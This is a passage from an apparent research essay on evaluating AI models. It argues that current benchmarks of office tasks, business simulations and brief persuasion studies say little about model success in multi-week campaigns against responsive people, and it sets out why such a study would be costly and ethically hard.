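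Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. This result concerns absolute performance, so it doesn't count against the general factor, which depends only on how models compare with each other.

### Campaigns against people who respond

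A task that takes a day or more of human work is very different from a campaign that lasts weeks against people who respond. A negotiator may spend a month seeking concessions from a company whose managers confer and change their demands, and a fraudster has to keep a victim's trust while relatives raise doubts. Such campaigns can fail even if every step was competent, because someone is trying to defeat them.

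The tests described above leave out much of the messiness of real work. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve working with other people and producing results that software can't score. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, describe the tasks in the Remote Labor Index as well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't show that AI could automate a whole profession.

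Some business simulations come closer to testing long interactions with people, because they include negotiation or competition over thousands of steps. But in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tested 18 models, a program with fixed rules decides how suppliers bargain, and in the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, the rivals are other AI agents. In the large British study of political persuasion, models talked with real people, but for only about nine minutes on average.

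No published study seems to have put many models through multi-week campaigns against people, so we have no estimate of how strongly success would load on the general factor. Even a modest study would be expensive. Running 20 four-week campaigns with each of 60 models would take 1,200 campaigns, and each model's success rate would still have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Researchers also couldn't ethically run fraud campaigns on people who hadn't agreed to take part, and people who know they are in a fraud experiment would be more suspicious than usual. Simulated people would be cheaper, but the persuasion tests showed how much a ranking of models can depend on the simulated persona.
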